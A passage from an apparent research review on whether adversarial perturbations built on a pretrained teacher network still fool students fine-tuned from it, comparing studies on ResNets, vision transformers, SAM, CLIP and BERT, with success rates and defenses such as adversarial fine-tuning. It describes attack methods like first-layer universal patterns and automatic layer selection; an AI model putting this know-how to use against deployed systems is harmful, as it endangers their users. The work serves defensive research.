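| VibCreg | 100% | 100% |

Fine-tuning made a clear difference only for ReSSL, whose rate fell from 98.93% to 70.65% when the attacker used CIFAR-10 images. Lei and colleagues say the rates are high because pretrained encoders are already close to convergence and change little in fine-tuning, but they do not report how much these encoders changed.

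The test also favored the attacker. STL-10 has nearly the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, so the students may have needed little change. Lei and colleagues fine-tuned only six of their ten encoders, and the four they left out included the three on which the attack had done worst when the encoder was frozen and both attacker and student used these two datasets. The results show that targeted matches can survive full fine-tuning on a similar task, but not whether they survive when the student's task differs from the teacher's as much as flower recognition differed from ImageNet in the 2018 study.

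Much of the carry-over to fine-tuned students could come from similarities between networks trained on the same images, rather than from inherited weights. Lei and colleagues also built altered images on one CIFAR-10 encoder and tested them on others pretrained separately with different methods. On average, these other encoders gave the images the target's label between 56% and 81% of the time, depending on which encoder was used to build them. Some pairs of encoders reached 99%, and the lowest was under 4%. The altering network may make carry-over between networks more likely, since it has to learn a pattern that works for many images instead of one tailored to a single pair of images.

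Pretraining can still make a measurable difference. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* compared 60 detectors with either ImageNet or face-recognition pretraining. After accounting for architecture and training data, one attack's success rate was 21.25 percentage points higher between detectors with the same kind of pretraining than between those with different kinds. However, the attacks targeted the detectors' final outputs, and many of the pairs had different architectures, so they could not have inherited the same weights. A direct test of inheritance would build matched inputs on one teacher, then compare how well they stay matched in its fine-tuned students and in students of a second teacher with the same architecture and training data but different random initial weights.

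## Do perturbations aimed at the teacher's early layers also disturb the student?

The backbone attack is easier than producing a matched input because it only has to push an image's representation away from its normal value. The attacker may be able to use a universal perturbation, a single small pattern that causes errors when added to most images, instead of altering each image separately.

First layers seem well suited to this, because a filter's response before ReLU is linear. For a filter w, an image patch x and a pattern δ,

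w · (x + δ) = w · x + w · δ,

so the pattern adds the same amount to every patch. As with any input, the filter's weight distance limits how much fine-tuning can change this amount. Batch normalization does not cancel it, because the running averages come from ordinary images.

Adding the pattern (0.05, 0, −0.05) to an input raises the response of the teacher's filter [1, 0, −1] by 0.1, whatever the input. It also raises the responses of the three students compared earlier, by 0.1 for the filters [1.05, −0.10, −0.95] and [2, −2, 0] and by 0.2 for [2, 0, −2]. By contrast, the spiked patch stopped matching the flat one in the first two students. But a pattern that affects the teacher may not affect a student. The teacher's filter ignores the middle pixel, so (0.05, 0.05, −0.05) also raises its response by 0.1, yet this pattern adds nothing in the student with [2, −2, 0].

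Imitating a target is much harder with a single pattern shared across images than with alterations made for each image. When Lei and colleagues switched to a shared pattern, the targeted success rate on frozen encoders fell from nearly 100% to averages of 35%, 76% and 9% on three tasks.

### A pattern that enlarges first-layer responses

Ban and Dong looked for the pattern that makes the teacher's first layer respond as strongly as possible:

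maximize the average of ‖T₁(x + δ)‖² over images x, with no pixel changed by more than 0.05

on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. They used ImageNet photographs and needed no information about the student's task. Their best version also enlarged the first layer's responses to images of random noise with varying brightness and contrast, which made the pattern less dependent on ImageNet.

They tested the pattern on students for ten tasks, including cars, pets, food, textures and house numbers. Two of the three teachers were ResNets pretrained with SimCLRv2, which trains a network to give similar representations to different versions of the same photograph. The third was a vision transformer pretrained as a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns to fill in hidden parts of images.

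Their attack success rate is the share of all perturbed test images that the student gets wrong. It therefore includes images that the student would have misclassified anyway. The table gives averages over the ten tasks:

| Teacher | Errors on ordinary images | Errors with every pixel brightened by 0.05 | Errors with the best competing perturbation | Errors with the first-layer pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
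| ResNet-101 | 12.7% | 13.0% | 59.3% | 72.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 13.6% | 13.8% | 69.3% | 77.8% |
| Vision transformer (MAE) | 12.3% | 12.5% | 77.7% | 95.3% |

Subtracting the ordinary errors still leaves increases of 59, 64 and 83 percentage points. Brightening the images had almost no effect, so the size of the change alone does not explain the errors. Random noise would have been a stricter control, since uniform brightening adds no edges or texture.

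The error rates behind the averages varied widely, from 11.4% for house numbers to 95.0% for pets among the ResNet-101 students. Ban and Dong ran each experiment only once. They also reported the best result from four stages of the search for a pattern, which probably makes all the success rates somewhat too high.

### Does early-layer survival explain the errors?

Ban and Dong chose to target the first layer based on their chart of weight changes. To test that choice, they divided each network into five parts and built patterns for each part separately. Patterns aimed at lower parts caused more errors in the students. On ImageNet, the middle parts were the best target.

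They also tried adding the last three parts of ResNet-50 to a pattern that already targeted the first two. Giving the later parts a small or moderate weight reduced the average error rate only slightly, from 72.6% to between 71.5% and 72.3%. When the later parts dominated, the rate fell to 62.4%. Both results fit the idea that fine-tuning weakens attacks on later layers more than attacks on early ones.

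Other results in the paper fit less well. The next table compares the basic first-layer pattern, built without random noise, with a universal perturbation designed to change the teacher's final labels:

| Teacher | Perturbation aimed at | Errors on ImageNet | Average errors in students |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Final labels | 94.6% | 59.3% |
| ResNet-101 | First layer | 37.4% | 66.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Final labels | 93.7% | 69.3% |
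| ResNet-50 | First layer | 45.5% | 71.2% |
| Vision transformer (MAE) | Final labels | 97.7% | 67.0% |
| Vision transformer (MAE) | First layer | 94.2% | 94.0% |

The perturbations aimed at final labels lost much of their effect after fine-tuning, as expected. But in both ResNets, the first-layer pattern caused far more errors in the students than in the teachers on ImageNet. A stable first layer could pass the disturbance on to the students, but it cannot explain why they made more errors than the teachers. The students' later layers, or their tasks, must have been more sensitive to it.

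Longer fine-tuning made one student more vulnerable. After 5 passes through STL-10, its accuracy was 95.4% on ordinary images and 55.0% on perturbed ones. After 19 passes, these figures were 97.0% and 29.0%. If fine-tuning weakened the attack mainly by moving the early layers away from the teacher's, the extra training should have made the student less vulnerable. Perhaps the later layers came to rely more on details that the pattern obscures, but the experiment did not test this.

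Ban and Dong offer another explanation, based on the images rather than the weights. While searching for a pattern, they compared the changes to it computed from different images. With the first-layer objective on ResNet-101, these changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.61, compared with 0.002 for a standard universal perturbation. A pattern that works on most ImageNet photographs should then also work on the student's images. This is plausible for a first layer, where the pattern adds the same amount to every patch before ReLU.

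However, the similarity score predicts success poorly. On ResNet-101, the perturbation with the lowest similarity, 0.0008, was the second most effective on students. On the vision transformer, two perturbations had similarities of 0.139 and 0.128 but caused average error rates of 94% and 53%.

The first layer was not always the best target. On students of a ResNet-50 pretrained with MoCo, a method related to SimCLR, the basic first-layer pattern caused an error rate of 53.9%, compared with 54.3% for a standard universal perturbation. On students of CLIP's ResNet-50, the basic pattern caused an error rate of 81.0%, compared with 89.1% for a pattern that enlarged the responses of every layer. With random noise added to the search, the first-layer pattern was the most effective on both groups of students, with error rates of 59.7% for MoCo and 93.6% for CLIP.

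The most direct test would be to measure how much the perturbation enlarges first-layer responses in the teacher and the student. Ban and Dong show feature maps for one photograph of a car. Fine-tuning had made the network respond to parts such as tires and lamps, but the perturbation raised the responses everywhere and hid those parts. This supports their explanation, but one photograph can't show how often it holds.

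### Pretraining changes which layer is vulnerable

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested the first-layer pattern on more kinds of teacher in *Downstream Transfer Attack*. The three teachers were vision transformers with the same architecture, all pretrained on ImageNet but by different methods. One was pretrained with MAE, another with DINO, which trains a network to give consistent outputs for different views of an image, and the third with AugReg, which trains on labeled images.

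The pattern's success depended heavily on the pretraining method. The table gives average error rates on ten tasks after full fine-tuning, along with two attacks that tailor an alteration to each image:

| Teacher's pretraining | Ordinary images | Universal pattern, first layer | Tailored attack, layer 8 | Tailored attack, layer chosen automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 17.6% | 94.7% | 71.4% | 94.8% |
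| AugReg | 13.4% | 34.4% | 93.6% | 96.4% |
| DINO | 11.7% | 23.0% | 82.5% | 88.1% |
| Average | 14.2% | 50.7% | 82.5% | 93.1% |

With MAE pretraining, the first-layer pattern made students do about as badly as random guessing on some tasks, with error rates of 90.0% on CIFAR-10's ten classes and 98.7% on CIFAR-100's hundred. The pattern also harmed students of MAE teachers on other tasks. In a student that labels every pixel of an image, it reduced a standard measure of overlap with the correct labels from 48.1 to 17.5. With DINO pretraining, the same kind of pattern added only about 11 percentage points to the error rate.

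The attack by Zheng and colleagues chooses its layer automatically. Inside these transformers, each image becomes 197 vectors called tokens, most of which correspond to patches of the image. The attack tries to minimize the average cosine similarity between the tokens of the ordinary image and those of the altered one,

(1/197) × Σ cos(T_k(x)_t, T_k(x′)_t),

where t runs over the tokens and k is the layer under attack. A similarity of 1 means that every token still points in its original direction, and 0 means that the tokens are perpendicular to their originals on average.

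The attack uses only the teacher and begins with the first layer. If it can push the similarity there below 0.25, it stops. Otherwise, it attacks layers 4 to 12 together, finds the four with the lowest similarity and attacks those again. On CIFAR-10, the student made more errors when similarity in the teacher was lower, whichever layer the attack used. The similarity was lowest at layers 1 to 3 with MAE, 7 to 9 with DINO, and 11 and 12 with AugReg.

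Zheng and colleagues suggest that MAE's early features are especially important because its later layers gradually reconstruct the image from them. DINO and AugReg put more emphasis on grouping similar images in the later layers. The researchers did not test this explanation.

The difference between the universal pattern and the automatic attack cannot come only from the choice of layer, because the automatic attack also tailors its alteration to each image and has a different objective. In tests on individual images, enlarging responses was less effective than the other objectives that Zheng and colleagues tried. They made a fairer comparison by applying the same attack to different layers. Early layers were still the best target with MAE, but middle layers were the best target with DINO and AugReg.

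These results limit how much the survival of early layers can explain. Later layers may change more in fine-tuning, but an attack on them can start with a larger effect. Suppose we measure distance relative to the usual size of each layer's representation. If an early attack moves a representation by 3 units and fine-tuning removes 0.5, the representation ends up 2.5 units from its normal value. If a late attack moves it by 10 and fine-tuning removes 5, it is still 5 units away. An early attack may also fail even if the first layer stays the same, because the layers above it may correct the disturbance or be unaffected by it.

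### Full fine-tuning compared with adapter methods

Adapter methods keep all the teacher's weights fixed and train small added parts. LoRA adds trainable corrections to some of the weight matrices, and AdaptFormer adds small trainable branches beside existing layers. Representations still change, because later layers receive the output of the added parts, but one might expect more of the teacher's weaknesses to remain.

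Across all three pretraining methods, Zheng and colleagues found higher success rates on students made with adapter methods. Subtracting the students' ordinary errors changes the comparison:

| Student made with | Ordinary errors | Universal pattern: total errors | Universal pattern: increase | Automatic attack: total errors | Automatic attack: increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 14.2% | 50.7% | 36.5 points | 93.1% | 78.9 points |
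| LoRA | 14.2% | 63.2% | 49.0 points | 95.2% | 81.0 points |
| AdaptFormer | 16.1% | 66.5% | 50.4 points | 95.3% | 79.2 points |

Under the automatic attack, AdaptFormer's apparent disadvantage nearly disappears, partly because error rates are already close to those of random guessing. The first-layer pattern leaves more room for differences, and it was clearly more effective on both kinds of adapter student.

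The task also mattered. In students with a DINO teacher, the automatic attack caused error rates on house numbers of 37.1% after full fine-tuning, 78.0% with LoRA and 90.3% with AdaptFormer, but the three methods differed much less on most other tasks. Goerttler and Obermayer's experiment may help explain this, since their network's layers changed more when it learned house numbers than when it kept its original labels.

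Zheng and colleagues also gave the teacher and student the same image and measured how similar their tokens were at layer 8. The tokens were more similar for altered images than for ordinary ones. They were also more similar for adapter students than for fully fine-tuned students.

This is the reverse of the danger with CKA, where a high score on ordinary images could conceal a difference on built inputs. A simple example shows how it can happen. Suppose an ordinary image has the representation (1, 0) in the teacher and (0, 1) in the student, which gives a cosine similarity of 0. If an alteration adds (3, 3) in both networks, the representations become (4, 3) and (3, 4), with a similarity of

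(4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 0.96.

The two representations are exactly as far apart as before, but they agree more because the same large disturbance now dominates both. Greater agreement on altered images is therefore good evidence that the student has inherited the disturbance, but not that the early layers in particular have stayed the same, because the comparison was made at layer 8 of 12, whose output depends on everything below it.

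### Attacks on frozen and adapted foundation models

Vision foundation models are large networks trained on broad collections of images and then used for many tasks. Developers often leave them frozen, in which case targeting the early layers gives an attacker no special advantage.

Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, attacked such backbones, including CLIP's. They altered images to disturb both the network's final representation and its attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the others. Attacking attention worked best in the last layer and slightly less well in earlier layers. On vision transformers that classify photographs, the combined attack succeeded 97% to 98% of the time while changing each pixel by no more than 2/255 of the brightness range.

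Lei and colleagues found in 2026 that even targeted attacks can work on CLIP. On average, their altered images received the target's label 89% to almost 100% of the time, depending on the student's task. This test, too, appears to have used an encoder that had not been fine-tuned.

Adapter methods are an intermediate case. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024) attacked students of the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines objects in images. The students were built to find shadows, camouflaged animals or objects, or organs in CT scans. Their encoders had been adapted with LoRA or similar added layers, and their output layers were new.

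A standard attack on SAM's encoder lowered the CT student's accuracy score, which measures overlap with the correct outlines, from 81.9 to 40.8. The attack moved representations much farther in SAM than in the student. On camouflaged objects, a task closer to SAM's own, the attack kept almost all of its effect. Adapter methods can therefore weaken an attack considerably when the new task is very different, even though they keep the teacher's weights fixed.

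Xia and colleagues largely overcame this loss. They disturbed the encoder's intermediate layers as well as its final output, and gave each intermediate layer a random weight to imitate the unknown effects of fine-tuning. This change alone lowered the CT score from 40.8 to 6.3, but it made little difference on camouflaged objects, where the standard attack already carried over well. The full method, which also starts from a universal perturbation, lowered the CT score to 5.2. *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (2025) reports another method, which uses only SAM's encoder and performs 12.7% better than earlier attacks across three kinds of student.

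### Results on fully fine-tuned models conflict

Full fine-tuning can provide much more protection than these results suggest. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, altered images to change a teacher's final representation as much as possible. They then tested the images on the teacher with a new classifier on top, and on students fine-tuned to classify ImageNet photographs. The table shows the accuracy that remained under attack on ten easily recognized ImageNet classes:

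| Teacher | No fine-tuning | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

(DINOv2 is a successor to DINO, and MSN is another method of pretraining without labels.)

LoRA hardly helped, which agrees with Zheng and colleagues. But the fully fine-tuned students still classified most of the altered images correctly, while those in the earlier study misclassified 93%. The teachers had already trained on ImageNet photographs or a larger collection that included them, so a difficult change of task cannot be the reason.

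Pulfer and colleagues limited the alterations to a root-mean-square change of about 2.6 brightness levels out of 255, while Zheng and colleagues allowed every pixel to change by 10, so the alterations in the earlier study could be up to four times as large. ImageNet also has far more training images than most of the ten tasks in that study, so students fine-tuned on it may have moved farther from their teachers. Pulfer and colleagues also always attacked the final representation, while the automatic attack searched for a vulnerable layer. This difference could matter especially for MAE, which was most vulnerable in its early layers.

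Older tests on convolutional networks also found limited carry-over from attacks on a teacher's outputs. In *Data-Free Adversarial Perturbations for Practical Black-Box Attack*, Huan, Wang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned four ImageNet teachers on three tasks. They then altered images by up to 10 brightness levels to disturb each teacher's final scores. The student gave a different label to between 22% and 30% of the images. On unaltered images, the students' error rates were 8% to 15%.

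Huan and colleagues also tested images built on the wrong teacher. These changed the student's label 15.0% of the time on average, compared with 25.9% for images built on the right teacher. The wrong teachers also had different architectures, so the advantage of using the right teacher may not come entirely from inherited weights.

The studies that found high error rates after full fine-tuning gave the attacker more choice of which layers to target. Ban and Dong compared different depths, and Zheng and colleagues selected layers for each teacher. None of these studies varied the layer, the size of the alteration and the amount of fine-tuning independently on the same students, so it remains unclear how much each factor contributed to the conflicting results.

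## Does carry-over stop when the student is pushed away from the teacher or the teacher is made robust?

Comparing students that differ in several ways at once, like the four attacked in 2018, can't show why an input carries over. A better test is to deliberately move one student away from its teacher, or start from a teacher that resists altered inputs, and then repeat the attack.

### Forcing a distance between student and teacher

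Wang and colleagues took students with frozen layers, unfroze everything and retrained them on their own data. The retraining minimized classification errors as usual, but under the condition

Σ ‖ |W| ∘ (T_K(x) − S_K(x)) ‖ > D.

The sum runs over the training images x, and K is the last copied layer. |W| gives more weight to neurons with strong outgoing connections, ∘ multiplies matching entries, and D is the minimum total distance. The attacker still built inputs on the original teacher.

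| Student | Accuracy | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 98.55% → 95.69% | 92.6% → 30.87% | 100% → 91.45% |
| Irises | 88.27% → 91.0% | 100% → 12.6% | 100% → 94.83% |

(The paper gives the original targeted rate for irises as 95.9% in its main experiment and 100% here.)

Targeted success fell as D rose, while the task, data and architecture stayed the same. This suggests that a close match depends on the student staying near its teacher, and it is much stronger evidence than a comparison of four unrelated students. The retrained students were also much more accurate than students made by ordinary full fine-tuning.

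The condition doesn't require matches to break, because a student could meet it with a shift that all images share. Most targeted attacks failed, so training must have produced other solutions, but shared shifts may explain some of the 30.87% that succeeded.

Another defense in the same paper had almost the same effect without changing the student. Wang and colleagues randomly deleted about 40% of an image's pixels before showing it to the original face student, repeated this three times and took the majority label. Accuracy on ordinary faces was 91.4%, while targeted attacks succeeded 30.3% of the time and untargeted attacks 92.47%. Targeted attacks evidently need such a precise match that disturbing either the image or the student can ruin it. Untargeted attacks are less sensitive to these changes, and the missing pixels alone don't explain their success, since the student still recognized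 most ordinary faces.

An example shows why targeted attacks are more fragile. Suppose the student gives the source's label to representations within 3 units of (0, 0), and the target's label to those within 3 units of (10, 0). An altered image at (9, 0) receives the target's label. If retraining moves it to (9, 4), its distance from the target's center is √17 ≈ 4.1, so the targeted attack fails. But it is √97 ≈ 9.8 from the source's center, so the student still mislabels it. Having five targets to choose from also made the untargeted attack easier.

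Retraining the face student took two hours, compared with several minutes for ordinary training. Retraining also hid the teacher's identity. Images built to reveal the teacher by producing even scores instead produced very uneven ones, with Gini coefficients above 0.98 for both students.

### Weaknesses that students inherit

Networks that never had a teacher provide another comparison. Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, trained ResNet-18 on seven tasks, both from scratch and from an ImageNet teacher. They then attacked each network using its own weights, changing each pixel by at most 0.5, apparently on a scale of 255. The table averages their results over the seven tasks:

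| Network | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 78.2% | 55.5% |
| Student with only the last layer trained | 72.0% | 3.3% |
| Fully fine-tuned student | 90.2% | 16.7% |
| Fully fine-tuned student of a robust teacher | 84.7% | 70.4% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute carry-over to non-robust features, which are patterns that help a network classify images but that tiny alterations can change. To test whether students get these features from the teacher, they built a universal perturbation on the teacher. It clearly reduced the students' accuracy but hardly affected the networks trained from scratch.

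The comparison with networks trained from scratch is needed to attribute carry-over to the copied layers, but it is imperfect. Those networks were harder to fool in general, so they might have resisted the perturbation for that reason. Further evidence for the role of the copied layers comes from a task with images of letters. Universal perturbations built on the finished student also worked on the student as it was at the very start of fine-tuning, when it had learned little from its own data.

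Students whose images were least like ImageNet generally lost the largest share of their accuracy under attack, even though unfamiliar tasks tend to change a network more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that non-robust features may transfer more easily than meaningful ones, so a student with an unfamiliar task relies on them more. These attacks used the student's own weights, so the result doesn't show that inputs built on the teacher carry over better to unfamiliar tasks.

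### What remains of a robust teacher

The usual way to make a teacher robust is adversarial training. At each step, the developer alters the training images to cause the network as much error as possible, then trains it on them. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which adversarial training raised the training time of a ResNet-18 from one hour to more than 20.

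A student can inherit a teacher's robustness by keeping the layers it copies from the teacher frozen. In *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) trained new last layers for CIFAR-10 on two ImageNet ResNet-50s, one robust and one ordinary. Under an attack that used the student's weights and changed pixels by up to 5 brightness levels, the robust teacher's student classified 22.66% of images correctly, compared with 0.01% for the ordinary teacher's student.

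Like Nern and colleagues, Liu and colleagues proved a limit on the damage an attack can do through a fixed encoder. In simplified form, the average increase in the student's loss is at most

M √(2 − 2c),

where M is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the representation. The number c, which they calculate from a training loss, stands for the similarity between the representations of ordinary and altered images. If c = 0.98, the increase is at most 0.2M. Fine-tuning the encoder can change c, so the limit for the teacher needn't hold for a fully fine-tuned student.

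Shafahi and colleagues tested how many layers of a robust network can be replaced before it loses its robustness. They divided robust networks into 17 blocks, reset the last few to random weights, and retrained those on ordinary images. Robustness didn't fall, and even rose slightly, when they replaced only the final layers, but it dropped suddenly as they replaced more. This experiment is harsher than ordinary fine-tuning because the retrained blocks started from random weights, but gentler because the dataset stayed the same.

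They also tried the reverse of Wang and colleagues' intervention. During full fine-tuning, they penalized the distance between the student's and teacher's representations just before the last layer. The teacher was a robust CIFAR-100 network, the student's task was CIFAR-10, and the attack could change pixels by up to 8 levels:

| Strength of the penalty | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on altered images |
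|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 89.07% | 0.61% |
| 0.001 | 86.15% | 4.70% |
| 0.0025 | 81.90% | 15.42% |
| 0.005 | 79.35% | 17.61% |
| 0.1 | 73.39% | 18.62% |
| Frozen layers instead | 72.05% | 17.70% |

With almost no penalty for differing from the teacher, fine-tuning erased nearly all the teacher's robustness. A stronger penalty preserved the robustness but lowered ordinary accuracy. Keeping a student close to its teacher therefore preserves the teacher's strengths as well as its weaknesses.

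The 0.61% comes from a test in which the attacker had the student's weights, so it doesn't show that inputs built on the teacher carry over 99% of the time. An attacker with only the teacher's weights doesn't know what fine-tuning changed and would normally do worse.

Robust teachers can also make students more accurate on ordinary images. In *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned 14,400 students from four ResNet-50 teachers. Students of the best robust teacher were more accurate than students of the ordinary teacher, especially when trained on few images. Retraining one to three blocks worked best. That would also leave most of the robust layers in place, but the accuracy comparison did not test whether these students resisted attacks.

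### Two results that seem to conflict

Two studies tested whether inputs built on a robust teacher carry over to its students, and their results look very different:

| | Zheng and colleagues | Ban and Dong |
|---|---|---|
| Robust teacher | XCiT, a vision transformer | ResNet-50 |
| Robust pretraining | Adversarial training on ImageNet, changes up to 8 levels | Adversarial version of SimCLRv2 |
| Largest change to a pixel in the attack | 10 levels | 12.75 levels |
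| Errors after full fine-tuning | Well below 30% | 68.9% |
| Errors with LoRA | Well below 45% | Not tested |

Ban and Dong concluded that students of robust teachers keep little robustness after ordinary fine-tuning. The 68.9% rate for these students is for the strongest version of the first-layer pattern, and it is only 9 points lower than the rate for students of the ordinary ResNet-50.

Both studies count every test image the student gets wrong, including ordinary mistakes, so the definition of success doesn't explain the disagreement. Ordinary mistakes also don't account for most of the 68.9%. Under the weakest of the eleven perturbations Ban and Dong tried, the students got 34.3% of images wrong, so their ordinary error rate was presumably no higher, and the first-layer pattern added about 35 points or more.

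Ban and Dong's larger alterations may explain part of the difference. The type of attack probably doesn't, since Zheng and colleagues also tried the first-layer pattern and found that every attack became much weaker. A difference between the teachers is a more likely explanation. Ban and Dong trained their own robust ResNet-50 but did not report how well it resisted attacks before fine-tuning. The amount of fine-tuning and the tasks could matter too. Among Ban and Dong's students, errors ranged from 25.9% on pets to 99.0% on CIFAR-100.

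The two results are therefore compatible. Robust pretraining can prevent much of the carry-over, but it doesn't guarantee that a fully fine-tuned student will be safe. The size of the alteration also matters. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, students of robust teachers kept 70.4% accuracy when pixels could change by at most 0.5 levels, while Shafahi and colleagues' almost unpenalized student kept 0.61% when pixels could change by up to 8 levels.

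In Zheng and colleagues' test, LoRA students had error rates on adversarial inputs almost 10 points higher than fully fine-tuned students, despite similar accuracy on ordinary images. LoRA keeps the robust teacher's weights fixed, which should help the student inherit its robustness. But it also keeps the student closer to the network on which the attacker builds the input, and that seems to have mattered more.

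### Training the student to resist

Developers can also use adversarial training during fine-tuning. Ban and Dong's results for ResNet-50 make it possible to compare this with using a robust teacher. The table gives errors caused by the same kind of first-layer pattern:

| Teacher | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.8% | 30.0% |
| Robust | 68.9% | 31.6% |

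Adversarial fine-tuning helped far more than a robust teacher, and combining the two worked no better than adversarial fine-tuning alone. Much of the remaining 30% may be ordinary mistakes, because after adversarial fine-tuning with an ordinary teacher, the error rate was between 22% and 31% for all eleven perturbations.

However, the student's robustness depends on which attacks it trains on. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned students on CIFAR-10 images that they had altered using the teacher. With the AugReg teacher, a student trained on images with first-layer patterns classified 97.9% of such images correctly, but only 26.3% of images from their automatic attack. A student trained on the automatic attack classified 87.8% of those images correctly, and 90.5% of images with first-layer patterns. But its accuracy on ordinary images was lower, at 90.5% compared with 97.7% for the student trained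 on patterns.

Newer defenses are designed to avoid this loss of ordinary accuracy. According to Lei and colleagues, an earlier method called Gen-AF raised accuracy under attack from 35.58% to 62.28% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%. Their method, ZePAD, combines two public encoders with different pretraining, both adversarially fine-tuned, and a third encoder trained only on the developer's ordinary images. The final label depends on how confident each part is, so an input built on one teacher is less likely to mislead the whole system. On traffic signs, ZePAD raised average ordinary accuracy from 79.2% to 94.5%, and its largest gain under attack was over 73 points. ZePAD changes the student's relation to the teacher and also adds a network that the attacker has never seen.

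*Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (John and Behmanush, 2026) is the newest evaluation of fine-tuned convolutional networks, but it is less informative. John and Behmanush attacked ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-V2 students using each student's own weights, so they did not measure carry-over. Their ResNet-50 classified 92.4% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, but at most 51.2% when random noise was added. The smallest change they tested was 0.001, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about a quarter of a brightness level. Noise that weak should hardly affect accuracy, so a difference in how they prepared the images may have caused much of the drop.

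Distance from one teacher also doesn't protect a student against inputs built on other networks. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, the average attack from another detector fooled its target on 7.2% or 19.5% of the images the target had classified correctly, depending on the attack method. Choosing the most effective source and method for each image raised this to 64.5%, even after excluding sources that shared the target's architecture or its complete set of manipulated training images. The 64.5% is an upper limit, because a real attacker would not know in advance which source would work, and some of the remaining sources shared the target's type of pretraining.

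## Do the same patterns hold in transformers and language models?

Several of the students attacked in earlier experiments were vision transformers, and nearly all current language models are also transformers. A transformer's first layers do not necessarily work like the edge filters of a convolutional network.

A transformer passes its tokens through a stack of blocks. In a text, a token stands for a word or part of a word instead of an image patch. Each block applies attention first, and then a small network called an MLP processes each token separately. In a common design, a block turns the tokens X into

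X̂ = X + Attention(Norm(X)) and X_out = X̂ + MLP(Norm(X̂)),

where Norm rescales each token.

A language model starts by looking up each token's vector in an embedding table, and text has no visual edges for the early layers to detect. A vision transformer starts with something like a convolution, since it multiplies every patch by the same weights, but its first block can already relate patches from opposite corners of the image.

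Each transformer block adds its output to the representation it receives. If that output is small compared with the representation, the block's weights can change a lot without much effect on the representation.

### Language encoders from before 2022

In *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021) fine-tuned three language encoders (RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA) on twelve tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. They used CKA to compare layers, looking only at the special token that the classifier reads.

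In RoBERTa and ALBERT, the student's early layers resembled the teacher's, while its late layers were largely unlike any layer of the teacher. The student's own layers formed two clusters, which in one ALBERT student were roughly the first 10 layers and the last 14.

ALBERT is an unusually good test because all its layers share the same weights, so fine-tuning changes them equally at every layer. Even so, the early representations stayed similar after fine-tuning and the late ones did not. This difference must come from the layers' inputs, including changes that have built up in the layers below. Larger changes in later representations therefore don't prove that the later layers' weights changed more.

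The early similarity has limited meaning, though, because the special token is the same for every text before the first block. In early layers, it contains only the information about the text that attention has added so far.

Two sibling ALBERT students had similar late layers even though both had moved away from the teacher. In the ResNet-50s fine-tuned on X-rays, by contrast, the siblings' changes had the least in common in the last stage. The ALBERT task had only two labels, which may explain the difference. If late layers represent little besides the answer, any two accurate students will have similar late layers.

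ELECTRA mostly lacked the two clusters. Phang and colleagues suspect that its different pretraining task is the reason.

They also skipped layers in trained RoBERTa students. Leaving out a single layer often made little difference, but leaving out the first caused a large drop on some tasks, so a layer that changes little can still be essential.

### Freezing most of BERT

*Identifying Sub-networks in Neural Networks via Functionally Similar Representations* (Gao, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar division in BERT, an encoder with 12 blocks. After the researchers fine-tuned BERT to tell positive from negative Yelp reviews, blocks 1 to 8 formed one group and blocks 9 to 12 another. Block 12 had begun to stand out by step 300, and blocks 9 to 11 did so later in training.

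They then froze the lower blocks and trained only the upper ones with a new classifier:

| Blocks trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 12 | 97.87% |
| 8 to 12 | 97.47% |
| 9 to 12 | 97.43% |
| 10 to 12 | 97.19% |
| 11 and 12 | 96.70% |
| 12 only | 93.11% |

Freezing the first eight blocks reduced performance by less than half a percentage point. If all of an input's tokens perfectly match a target's at block 8, the input must carry over to a student with those blocks frozen, as it would in a convolutional network with frozen layers.

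When Gao and colleagues kept the first four blocks of BERT and discarded the other eight, accuracy was 97.86%. The early blocks can evidently learn the task too, so the accuracies above don't show that only the late blocks can. The task is easy, and a harder one might need changes throughout the network.

### A vision transformer and a ResNet compared

*Characterization of topological structures in different neural network architectures* (Świder, 2024) compared pretrained networks with versions fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. The method treats the images of one class as points in a layer's representation. It connects points that are closer than a threshold distance, then records how clusters merge and loops appear as the threshold grows.

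In the vision transformer, teacher and student were alike at block 2, began to separate at block 5 and were clearly distinct by block 7. A network with random weights differed from both at block 2. ResNet-50 behaved similarly, although when Świder looked only at clusters, its student had already separated from the teacher in the second of four stages. The evidence is groups of points in two-dimensional plots, so it doesn't measure precisely how large the change is.

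The method also does not account for which image is which. Suppose a teacher places images A, B and C at 0, 1 and 5 on a line, and the student places them at 5, 1 and 0. The gaps between neighboring points are 1 and 4 in both cases, so the record of merging clusters is the same. But A and B are 1 apart in the teacher and 4 apart in the student. If an attacker had matched A to B in the teacher, the match would be much worse in the student. The distance that Gao and colleagues used has the same limitation.

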